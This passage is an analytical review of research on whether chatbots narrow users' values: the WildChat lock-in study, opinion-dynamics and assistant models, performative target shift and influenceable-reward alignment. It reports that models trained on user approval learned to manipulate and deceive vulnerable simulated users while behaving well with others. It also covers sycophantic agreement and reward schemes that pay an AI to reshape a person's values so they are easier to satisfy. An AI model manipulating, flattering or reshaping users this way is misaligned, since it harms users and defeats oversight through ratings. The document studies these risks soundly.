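Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for narrowing across a whole population of users. They suspected that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them to other people and then learn them again in a stronger form. They built a mathematical model of this loop. Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. They had about 740,000 conversations after removing messages that seemed automated.

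They measured the diversity of the concepts that came up in users' messages. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup", and software arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. To score a set of messages, the researchers considered random pairs of concepts from it and found the smallest branch that contained both:

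diversity = 1 − log(average of N / n) / log N

N is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and n is the number in the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a pair. If every pair is unrelated, that branch is the whole tree, so n equals N and diversity is 1. If all the concepts are identical, n is 1 and diversity is 0. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, a set of messages would score 0.5 if the smallest shared branch for every pair had 100 concepts.

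Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, diversity for GPT-3.5 fell if the researchers included messages that seemed automated and rose if they left them out. The overall trend is therefore unclear.

The evidence about new versions is stronger. The researchers could study three dates when the site switched to a new version of one of the models, and each time the trend in value-laden diversity turned downward. Gradual changes, such as a slowly changing user base, would not normally cause the trend to bend suddenly on a particular date. For two of the switches, most other measures of diversity gave the same result. For the last GPT-3.5 update, most did not, and on one measure diversity appeared to rise.

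Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, so that the arrival of different people could not explain the result. All six of their measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Other causes remain possible. WildChat has no GPT-4 conversations for about four months in the middle of the period. People may also have started using the two models for different purposes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that requests for information fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat conversations. People looking things up probably mention a wider range of subjects than people polishing an essay, so this shift alone could reduce diversity. However, a gradual change in tasks would explain the long-term trend better than the sudden bends.

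The sample is also unusual. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), another study that uses WildChat, notes that the dataset's users opted in through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They may have had more technical interests than most ChatGPT users, although Qiu and colleagues describe the sample as free of self-selection.

Even if new versions did reduce diversity, the cause may not have been a loop in which the model learned from its users. A new version might write shorter answers or refuse more political questions, which would lead users to raise fewer topics. The measure also doesn't capture disagreement. Two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate would score as similar because they mention many of the same concepts. If one person wrote about abortion and another about fasting, they would score as different even if their values were identical.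 The study therefore gives some evidence that people's topics narrowed, but very little about whether their values did.

### Trust in surveys and in use

In the poll on spiritual advice, three in ten US adults rated AI as equal to a pastor, but users openly submitted to AI far less often in conversations with Claude. About 1 in 3,900 of those conversations showed what Sharma and colleagues call severe authority projection, in which a user treats the AI as a master or a divine guide.

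These figures are compatible. Agreeing with a statement in a poll has no consequences for the respondent, and someone can trust a chatbot as much as a pastor while trusting neither very much. Most conversations with Claude are also about code or schoolwork, which gives users no occasion to reveal such trust. People who ask for guidance often have other advisers. Anthropic found that 22% of them mentioned turning to family, friends, professionals or other digital sources, and the true share is probably higher, since users have little reason to bring it up. A more useful survey would ask people what they did the last time a chatbot's advice conflicted with their own view.

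### What one company's records can establish

Anthropic's data show that some people let a chatbot make moral judgments for them, usually on purpose and most often in conversations about their personal lives. An experiment with invented dilemmas could not have shown this.

The rates may not apply to other chatbots, which attract different users and respond differently to the same request. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results, though it published several that reflect badly on its product. Claude models also did most of the rating. If they rate a kind of advice as normal, they may not flag it when another Claude model presses it on a user.

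The most serious gap is the lack of follow-up. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked otherwise. It suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance. Interviews would help, but people are often unaware of what influenced them.

Companies could learn more by randomly giving some consenting users a version of the chatbot that responds to moral questions by asking users for their own judgment, then comparing these users with others a year later. Researchers outside the companies could run a similar trial using a tool that Qiu and colleagues suggest, a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies before the user sees them. Either trial could test for narrowing by comparing the reasons participants give for their answers to new dilemmas at the start and end of the year.

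## Mathematical models of AI and users learning from each other

A year or two of chat records can't show where decades of mutual influence between people and AI would lead, so some researchers build mathematical models. They choose rules for how people and AI influence each other, then work out the long-run result. Qiu and colleagues, whose test on ChatGPT conversations gave mixed results, built a model to explain lock-in, in which a belief or value becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

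### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Suppose 100 doctors want to know the average number of days patients take to recover from an operation. Each doctor sees one new patient a week. A doctor's average will probably be somewhat wrong after only a few patients, but it approaches the true figure as the doctor sees more.

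The doctors never speak to one another. Each doctor regularly gives the AI their current estimate and the amount of evidence behind it. The AI combines these estimates and announces its own, which each doctor then combines with their own patient records. The doctors and the AI all give more weight to estimates based on more evidence, which is the correct method if the sources are independent.

But these sources aren't independent. Suppose there is only one doctor, who has seen four patients. The AI learns this doctor's estimate and repeats it. The doctor mistakes this for evidence from four other patients, and becomes as confident as someone who has seen eight. The AI then learns from the doctor again, this time with eight patients' worth of evidence, and the doctor adds those eight to the original four to make twelve, even though there are still only four patients.

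People usually discount what others tell them, and the model allows for this. The AI's trust in each person is λ1, and each person's trust in the AI is λ2. A trust of 0.1 means counting the other side's evidence at a tenth of its stated amount:

AI's evidence = λ1 × (total evidence of all the people)

a person's evidence = own patients + λ2 × (AI's evidence)

### The threshold for lock-in

N is the number of participants including the AI, so there are N − 1 people. If each person sees one patient, that evidence comes back to each of them as if they had seen (N − 1)λ1λ2 extra patients. The outcome depends on whether this product is greater than 1.

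With 100 doctors and both trusts at 0.09, the AI counts 100 patients as 9, and each doctor counts those 9 as 0.81 of a patient. The next echo is 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66, and later echoes keep shrinking. Each patient ends up counting about 5.3 times, which makes the doctors overconfident. The group still finds the truth, because later patients eventually get the same extra weight as earlier ones.

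With both trusts at 0.11, the AI counts 100 patients as 11, and each doctor counts those 11 as 1.21 patients, so the echo grows by 21% on every round trip. After 50 round trips, a doctor's first patient counts about 79,000 times, while a new patient counts once. Later patients can hardly change the answer that the earliest ones settled. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a product of 1.1, and the group settled on a false answer every time.

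However, "false" here only means "not exactly right". If only the doctors collect evidence and the trusts are 0.11, the equations imply that the final estimate is about as accurate as if every doctor had stopped after 21 patients. If recovery times have a standard deviation of five days, the average of those 2,100 patients would typically be wrong by about a tenth of a day. The error would be much larger if the first patients were all unusual in the same way. It would also be larger if a new surgical technique later halved recovery times, because the doctors would be too confident in the old figure to change it.

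### Testing the assumptions

With ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, trust of just 0.0001 on each side would give a product of 9, which is above the threshold. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' evidence instead of adding it up, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ2, however many users there are. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's evidence more than their own.

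People might also lower their trust over time. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in still occurs when trust varies between people and changes slowly, as long as the combined product stays clearly above 1. The same equations imply that the echoes shrink if the product falls below 1. An echo that had grown for 50 round trips at trusts of 0.11 would return to its original size after about 45 round trips at 0.09. The false belief is locked in only while trust stays high. A doctor who kept separate records would eventually have a reason to lower their trust, because the average for their own patients would keep approaching the truth and would no longer match the AI's supposedly near-certain figure.

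The assumption that people never notice their own views being repeated back to them is harder to accept. The general theorem doesn't distinguish people from AI, so it also covers a dozen colleagues who talk only to one another. If each counted the others' evidence at a tenth of its stated amount, the relevant number would be 11 × 0.1 = 1.1, and they would lock in a false belief without any AI. Colleagues do sometimes convince one another of something false, but not every time, so people are probably better at discounting repeated evidence than the model assumes. They may be worse at it with a chatbot, since they can't see whose views it has learned from.

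In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model people who talk to each other as well as to an AI. People in the model average the beliefs they hear instead of adding up evidence, so their confidence can't grow without limit. They eventually agree even without the AI, so the AI only changes what they agree on. They belong to either a majority or a minority group and listen mostly to their own. Some ways of weighting the two groups in the AI's training data reliably bring the final belief closer to the truth if the AI updates slowly enough on current beliefs, but practically none do if it updates quickly.

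How much training weight each group gets matters because the majority already has too much influence. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and both rely on the AI equally, the AI makes the final belief less accurate when more than 80% of its training weight goes to the majority. Accuracy improves on every topic when a separate AI system for each topic learns from the people who know that topic best. Replacing these systems with a single global one makes accuracy worse on at least one topic. A feedback loop can therefore help people learn, depending on how fast it runs and whose views it includes.

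### A simulation with 100 language-model agents

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation that used conversations instead of equations. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 agents with opinions on questions from the Reddit forum Change My View, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, every agent consulted an "authority", played by the same model with access to the group's opinions, and then stated its own opinion again. The agents' instructions described the authority as an expert and specified how much to trust it.

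The group ended near one extreme on all four topics. One question was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The agents' opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, began in two camps with an overall average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9.

The agents' instructions to take an unambiguous stance and not to call an issue complex probably contributed to this result, because an agent that moved towards the middle couldn't easily stay there.

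The agents may also have drifted towards GPT-4.1-Nano's own opinion. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions among agents from three other model families. Their predictions of the group's average opinion had up to 88% less error when they included a pull towards an opinion that depended on the model and the topic. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same tendency and shows that training a model on a particular opinion moves its bias towards that opinion.

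One result from Qiu and colleagues fits this explanation better than their own. In an example about population decline, the group strongly agreed with a position at first and strongly disagreed with it by the end. A loop that only amplified the group's existing views should have strengthened its agreement.

Language models are also doubtful substitutes for people in such simulations. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions before and after they read three comments from the same Reddit forum. They then had six language models simulate each person's response. Even when given the person's starting opinion, the models changed position more often than people did, though by smaller amounts. Over 200 rounds, many small changes could make simulated agents' opinions converge where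 real people would have kept their original views.

An earlier version of the simulation by Qiu and colleagues shows how much such results can depend on one design detail. Agents consulted an AI tutor and edited a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, the whole list ended up being about one topic, research integrity in one run and the thalamus (a part of the brain) in the other. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the rule that cut the list back to 100 items. They abandoned that design and published the failure. The later simulation shows that language models can converge under the instructions they were given, but it adds little evidence that people would.

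### When there is no correct answer

The doctors ought to end up agreeing, because their question has one right answer. They agree on both sides of the threshold, but above it they agree on something false instead of the truth. The threshold therefore doesn't predict when people will become more alike, which is what matters for the convergence of values.

To apply the model to values, researchers would have to drop its assumption of a shared truth. A chaplain and a surgeon considering how much loyalty matters aren't taking noisy measurements of the same quantity, so the model would have to give each their own starting point. Researchers would also have to replace evidence with something like conviction, which can grow through repetition without anyone making a mistake in counting. Finally, they would need another definition of a bad outcome, such as a narrower range of values or a change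 that people would reject on reflection.

The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard way to give people separate starting points. Each person has a fixed private opinion and expresses an opinion that depends partly on it and partly on what others express. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) add an AI that edits what people say to each other, as when a social network offers to improve a post. They first tested nine language models on real posts and arguments. Despite instructions to preserve the meaning, the models tended to shift the opinions expressed in a consistent direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

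In the simplest version of their model, an opinion is a number from 0 to 1 and the AI pulls every message towards the same point, ν:

edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Suppose m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8. One edit then moves an opinion of 0.5 to 0.53. If people give 20% of the weight to their private opinion and 80% to the edited messages they read, a population that averages 0.5 will settle at about 0.59. The average moves almost three times as far as it would with a single edit, because people respond to edited messages and the AI then edits their responses.

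Whether people also become more alike depends on who listens to whom. If everyone gives equal weight to everyone else, the AI moves the average but leaves the differences between people as they would be without it. But if there are two equal communities, and people give 90% of their attention to their own, the gap between the communities settles at 56% of its original size without the AI and 47% with it. The gap is smaller with the AI because the AI exerts the same pull on every message between neighbours.

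This change isn't permanent, because private opinions never change in the model. If the AI were removed from the network, people would return to the views they would have held without it. The hospital committee would go back to arguing about wishes and promises once the system was off. A model could represent members who have nothing left to say only if it also let private opinions change.

### Personal assistants in a changing society

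In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind let the values themselves change. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The model represents each person's values as a point with 60 coordinates, 40 for values that matter throughout society and 20 for those specific to a community. A second point represents the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. This second point moves gradually, as when a population ages, or suddenly, as after a technological breakthrough.

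At each step, people explore at random, move towards the values of their social contacts and learn from current conditions. The assistant also pulls them towards its record of their past values. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of the assistant's pull "alignment strength", though they admit that this use of the term is unusual. It measures how much the assistant influences its user, not how well it does what the user wants.

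If conditions change at a steady speed, people fall behind by a fixed number of steps:

lag = (a + r) / (r × w)

Here a is alignment strength (0.1 by default), r is how quickly the assistant updates its record (0.1), and w is how quickly people learn from conditions (0.05). The table shows what the equations imply for different values of a, with r and w at their defaults. The last column uses an extension in which institutions also follow people's values, here at the rate w. It gives society's speed of change as a share of its speed if institutions didn't wait for people.

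| Alignment strength | Lag behind steady change | Time to close half the gap after a sudden change | Society's speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI influence) | 20 steps | about 14 steps | 1/2 |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 steps | about 25 steps | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | about 80 steps | 1/7 |

When conditions don't change, the lag disappears at any strength. An assistant that updates its record quickly also does little harm. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 at the default strength reduces the lag from 40 steps to 24.

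In the simulations of sudden change, recovery also took longer at higher strengths, and the delay rose sharply when strength exceeded 0.25 and the assistant updated at a rate below 0.1. After an extreme shock, people with a strength of 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with a strength of 0.5 stayed far from the values that would have served them best, and they kept using their assistants because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. But that simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, and they prove that the effect of any shock eventually fades in their basic model, so lock-in there means a long delay rather than a permanent state.

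The model also assumes that current conditions lead people towards the right values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for example if a society is abandoning its protections for human rights. An assistant that held people to their earlier values would then protect them, and the lag in the table would be a benefit.

In the basic model, assistants don't make people more alike, because each one pulls its user towards that user's own past. Strong social influence does make people more alike, with or without AI. Assistants also do so in an extension where developers give them all the same built-in values. Suppose circumstances favour a value of +1 in one group and −1 in another, the groups have no contact, and the built-in value is 0. If the assistants weigh the built-in value and the user's values equally, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the model's default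 settings, half as far apart as they would otherwise be. Assistants can also become more alike by learning from each other's output, even if their users never meet.

Real chatbots probably combine both kinds of pull. Claude mostly supported its users' own values, but it also tended to bring up "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice.

### What the models would need from data

In these models, an AI that pulls everyone towards the same point is more likely to make people's values alike than one that reflects each person's past. The effect is larger when people learn little from their own experience, and when they hear mostly from others whom the same AI has influenced. The models are much less informative about other forms of narrowing because they represent values as positions on fixed scales. They can't represent a nurse who stops considering a doctor's promise altogether, or a retired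 teacher who comes to understand dignity more coarsely. Tomašev and colleagues also keep the same people throughout, so they leave out how law schools and water agencies changed by hiring new staff.

No model can establish whether its conditions hold in practice. The lag of 40 steps can't be converted to years, because nobody has measured how far a typical week of advice moves a person's values or how quickly the effect fades. In the experiments, some effects faded by the next task and others lasted at least two weeks, so a model of daily advice could predict almost no lasting effect or a large one, depending on which result the modeller used.

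The models imply a way to test whether a feedback loop or a chatbot's built-in lean is making users' values converge. A company could give separate copies of the chatbot to two groups of consenting users with different values, and retrain each copy only on its own group's conversations. If the loop is responsible, each group should become more uniform around the views it started with. If the built-in lean is responsible, both groups should move towards the same values.

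## Why changing values are a problem for preference-based alignment

If AI advice changes people's values, it also changes the standard by which preference-based alignment judges AI systems. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) calls this performative target shift, in which an AI system influences the preferences and values that people later use to evaluate it. In Großmann's example, widespread contact with AI gradually makes people more accepting of AI systems that act on their own. Another example would be the hospital committee, whose ratings of its AI system rose as its standards changed.

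Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. If a bank predicts that people in one district will default on their loans, it may charge them more, and more of them will then default. The bank can retrain its model on the new data, but the retrained model soon changes the data again, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains. Retraining can also reach a point where the model stops changing. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on data it has shaped gives back the same model. A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. A chatbot could be stable because its users had come to share its values, and retraining would then not correct those values even if they were bad.

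### How influenced preferences get into training

Developers learn preferences from paid raters, from users' approval and from an assistant's record of one person. Influence can enter through all three.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that developers often treat paid raters' answers as a gold standard, although the questions usually have no true answer. A rating influenced by AI therefore looks like any other. In an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as New Yorkers' reasons for getting vaccinated or not. Each excerpt went to five workers, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Workers without help chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked, while those who could see GPT-4's suggestions chose between 81% and 87%.

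The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the workers' labels on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.47 against the unassisted workers and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, so its score rose only because the workers' labels had become more like its own. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data appeared 4 times without suggestions and 19 times with them.

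These workers had the suggestions in front of them, so the experiment shows a strong influence on how they did the task but provides little evidence about their values. The unassisted labels weren't necessarily right either, since workers often disagreed about them. But a rater who discusses moral questions with a chatbot at home might be influenced in the same way at work, though more weakly, and nobody would record it.

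User approval can shape a model more directly. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said that this change, combined with others, may have helped make the model sycophantic. Developers still train on live feedback, and *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that doing so substantially improved an agent's recommendations. But if shoppers gradually come to like whatever an agent tends to recommend, their feedback will make that change in taste look like an improvement in the agent.

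*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that language models trained on the approval of simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to notice in average results. Real users may be harder to fool than simulated ones, but the experiment shows that training on approval can reward manipulation. Sharma and colleagues also found that users rated potentially distorting conversations above average, which suggests that real approval is not a reliable safeguard.

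The way developers collect human feedback affects how much it rewards agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker pattern in three large datasets. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable response from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among paid workers acting as users, 8.6 among visitors to the voting site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset that sampled people from five countries.

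Much of this agreement was deserved, because the user was right. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. A bias towards agreement would entrench any values that people had already picked up from AI, although it doesn't by itself change anyone's values.

An assistant's picture of a user acts as an alignment target specific to that person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to draw unwarranted agreement, each from an invented user. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference,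 so the models were responding to who the user seemed to be.

A good match between a profile and its user is also ambiguous. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, people's use of their assistant depends only on the distance between their values and the assistant's record of them:

probability of use = e^(−γ × distance²)

Here γ sets how quickly people stop using an assistant that misjudges them. The distance shrinks just as much when the person moves towards the assistant's record as when the assistant learns about the person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a method which only satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

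### A model in which the AI can change the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds this problem into the mathematics that alignment researchers already use. They usually start with a Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting over time. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. In this standard model, the reward function represents what a person wants and never changes.

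Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

M = (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

- S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a changes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
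- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person gives to a step when their state of mind is θ.

When a person's preferences can change, the same step can have two different scores, and the AI's action can determine which one the person gives. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI shows him one, he becomes a believer and wants more. He scores the first at −100 and each later one at +100. They call a case like this normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under every set of preferences Bob could come to have.

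A designer therefore has to choose which state of mind scores each step. Two of the simplest choices, over H steps, are:

total by current values = R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ1(step 1) + … + R_θH−1(step H−1)

total by original values = R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ0(step 1) + … + R_θ0(step H−1)

The first formula scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step. An AI that maximises the total score will turn Bob into a believer whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later rewards outweigh his initial objection.

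### Ten periods of one life

In an invented example, Daniel is a joiner who cares about his work, friends, ageing father and choir. If his AI assistant leaves his values alone, his life scores 6 in each period by those values. The assistant could instead bring him to care only about work and income. He would then take on more jobs and be delighted with the results. Each period would score 9 by his new values but only 4 by his original ones, because he would have left the choir and would seldom see his father.

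| Over ten periods | Judged by his original values | Judged by the values he holds at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Values left alone | 60 | 60 |
| Values narrowed | 40 | 90 |

If the designer judges by Daniel's current values, the assistant should narrow them, because that makes him easier to satisfy and scores 90, compared with 60 for leaving them alone. If the designer judges by his original values, the assistant should leave them alone, which scores 60, compared with 40 for narrowing them.

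The second answer, judging by original values, seems wrong when the same numbers describe a different person. Daniel's sister Ines starts out caring only about work and income, and her life scores 6 a period by those values. Her assistant could help her come to care about friends, family and music too. She would earn less, so her new life would score 4 a period by her original values, but it would score 9 by her new ones and she would be glad of the change. If we judge by her original values, the assistant must not help her change either, because her current life totals 60 and the new one totals 40.

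The numbers don't distinguish Ines from Daniel. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where the AI's influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. The siblings might differ in what they wanted to become. Ines may have wished for years that she cared about more than her job, while Daniel may never have wished to care about less. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes, not the change from one set of values to another.

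How far ahead an AI plans also matters. Suppose that Daniel spends three periods living the narrower life before his values change. Over ten periods, narrowing still scores higher than leaving him alone, because 3 × 4 + 7 × 9 is 75. Over five periods, it scores 3 × 4 + 2 × 9, or 30, the same as leaving him alone. A short planning horizon can therefore remove the reason to influence him. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which the AI can cause one irreversible change. They show that if the person's average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, judging by current values rewards the influence once the horizon is long enough.

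Short planning horizons also cause problems. Clickbait gets an immediate click, but users later stop trusting the site. An AI that plans only one step ahead will keep serving clickbait.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose evaluation counts, and each rule amounts to a different notion of alignment. The table applies them to Daniel, assuming that his values change at once and would have stayed the same without the AI.

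| Notion of alignment | Values that judge each period | Result for Daniel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he holds at that moment | Narrows, 90 to 60 | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he holds at the end | Narrows, 90 to 60 | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those he held at the start | Leaves alone, 60 to 40 | Can lock in old values |
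| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have held without the AI | Leaves alone, 60 to 40 | Can't help him improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves alone | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one period at a time | Narrows, 9 to 6 | Less capable, and quick influence still pays |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
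| ParetoUD | All the sets he could come to hold | Leaves alone | Often only inaction passes |

Carroll and colleagues devised the last rule, which allows an AI's policy only if it is at least as good as having no AI by every set of values the person could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that can't be made better by one set of values without becoming worse by another. An assistant that did Daniel's tax return would probably pass, since he would welcome that with or without the choir. One that broadened Ines's life would fail, because it would be worse than having no AI by her original values.

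Protecting someone's original values doesn't always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues borrow philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into writing. He comes to hate writing, but the AI keeps pushing because it still scores his life by his original ambition. So the natural shifts and initial reward rules can also permit influence that a person has reason to reject.

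Regular retraining doesn't solve this either. If Bob is already a believer when developers record his preferences, serving those preferences means keeping him a believer. When the developers ask him again, he will say he wants to stay as he is.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is impractically cautious. This applies to standard chatbot training too. They compare it to final reward because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The training also resembles myopic reward when it scores one response at a time.

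The argument uses counterexamples to show that each rule fails in at least one simple case, but it does not establish how often such cases arise or how much harm they do. It also assumes that the designer knows every set of values a person could reach and how each action would affect them. Real designers know far less, but better data alone would not remove the difficulty, because the rules fail even with full knowledge. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count. That is some comfort, but a chatbot's habits affect millions of people, while a friend who gives bad advice affects only a few and can see how they are doing.

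### Telling real change from noise

Following people's changing values requires detecting the changes first. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two invented patients should get a kidney. Each patient was described by eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over at most two weeks.

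On average, people changed their answer to the same pair of patients 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed it least when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and more when some facts favoured each. Many also seemed to change how they decided. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models matched slightly less closely when the sessions were further apart.

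They also measured how many facts a person relied on, using entropy. If w₁ to w₈ are the shares of a person's decisions that the model attributes to each fact, then:

entropy = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + … + w₈ ln w₈)

Entropy is about 2.08 for someone who gives all eight facts equal weight, 0.69 for someone who relies equally on two, and 0 for someone who relies on only one. A fall in entropy is therefore close to the form of narrowing in which fewer considerations count.

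Entropy fell over the sessions in two groups that together made up almost half the participants, though no AI was advising them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, and the choices alone don't show which is right. People may have grown tired and concentrated on one or two facts to save effort, in which case an AI should learn from their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making the choices, in which case their later answers are better.

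Another 153 people often changed their answers and kept changing the weight they gave each fact. A preference model based on the Bradley–Terry method had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable group. For most of the sessions on which the researchers trained the model, its error rate for this group also rose as people made more choices after training.

These results make AI influence harder to detect. If a nurse changed 9 of 60 answers after a month of talking to a chatbot, that would be no more than people change within days on their own. Changes in a consistent direction would be better evidence, since random changes should mostly cancel out. But tiredness also shifts answers in a consistent direction, because it makes people rely on fewer facts. Researchers would need a comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, and they would need to ask people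 for their reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend. The study can't show how far moral choices drift over years, and its participants were lay people making decisions about hypothetical patients.

### How alignment papers treat values

Of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, 53% treated values as static and 82% used preferences to represent values. The first figure is much less reliable than the second. Pairs of annotators agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static or dynamic, which is barely better than chance. They also classed values as static when a paper mentioned that values change but didn't explain how. Some of the 53% may not have addressed the question at all, which is reasonable in a paper about, say, making training cheaper. The papers date from 2016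 to 2024, so the review misses most of the recent work on changing preferences.

### How far developers can protect preference data

A defender of preference-based alignment could accept all this and still keep preferences as the target. Developers could collect people's preferences away from AI influence, hold on to older data, and measure how much the AI is changing those preferences.

Separate collection clearly protects against influence in the moment. Schroeder and colleagues could tell that GPT-4's higher score was misleading only because some workers had labelled the same excerpts without help. Any developer can keep such a group. Careful sampling may also help, since the answers in Community Alignment favoured agreement so little. Neither step removes values that raters have already absorbed from chatbots in daily life. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so raters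 who never use them are scarce and probably unusual in other ways. How much this matters depends on how long AI's effects last. A short break before rating would be enough if they fade by the next task, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, but no practical break would be long enough if they build up over years.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge would avoid relying on preferences that AI has influenced, but it could introduce another bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then chose 20 values likely to encourage inappropriate agreement and trained a small model on each. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often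 when the judge rewarded the value than when it rewarded the opposite.

Older data offers more lasting protection. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model a loop in which users pick their favourite outputs, the developer trains the next version on those picks, and users' tastes drift towards what the new version produces. The developer can mix in a fixed set of reference data:

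next version = (1 − η) × reference data + η × users' picks

If η is 1, so that the developer trains only on users' picks, an output with a large enough early lead eventually replaces all the others, and users' tastes settle on it. If the share of reference data is large enough, the system ends up at the same mixture wherever it started.

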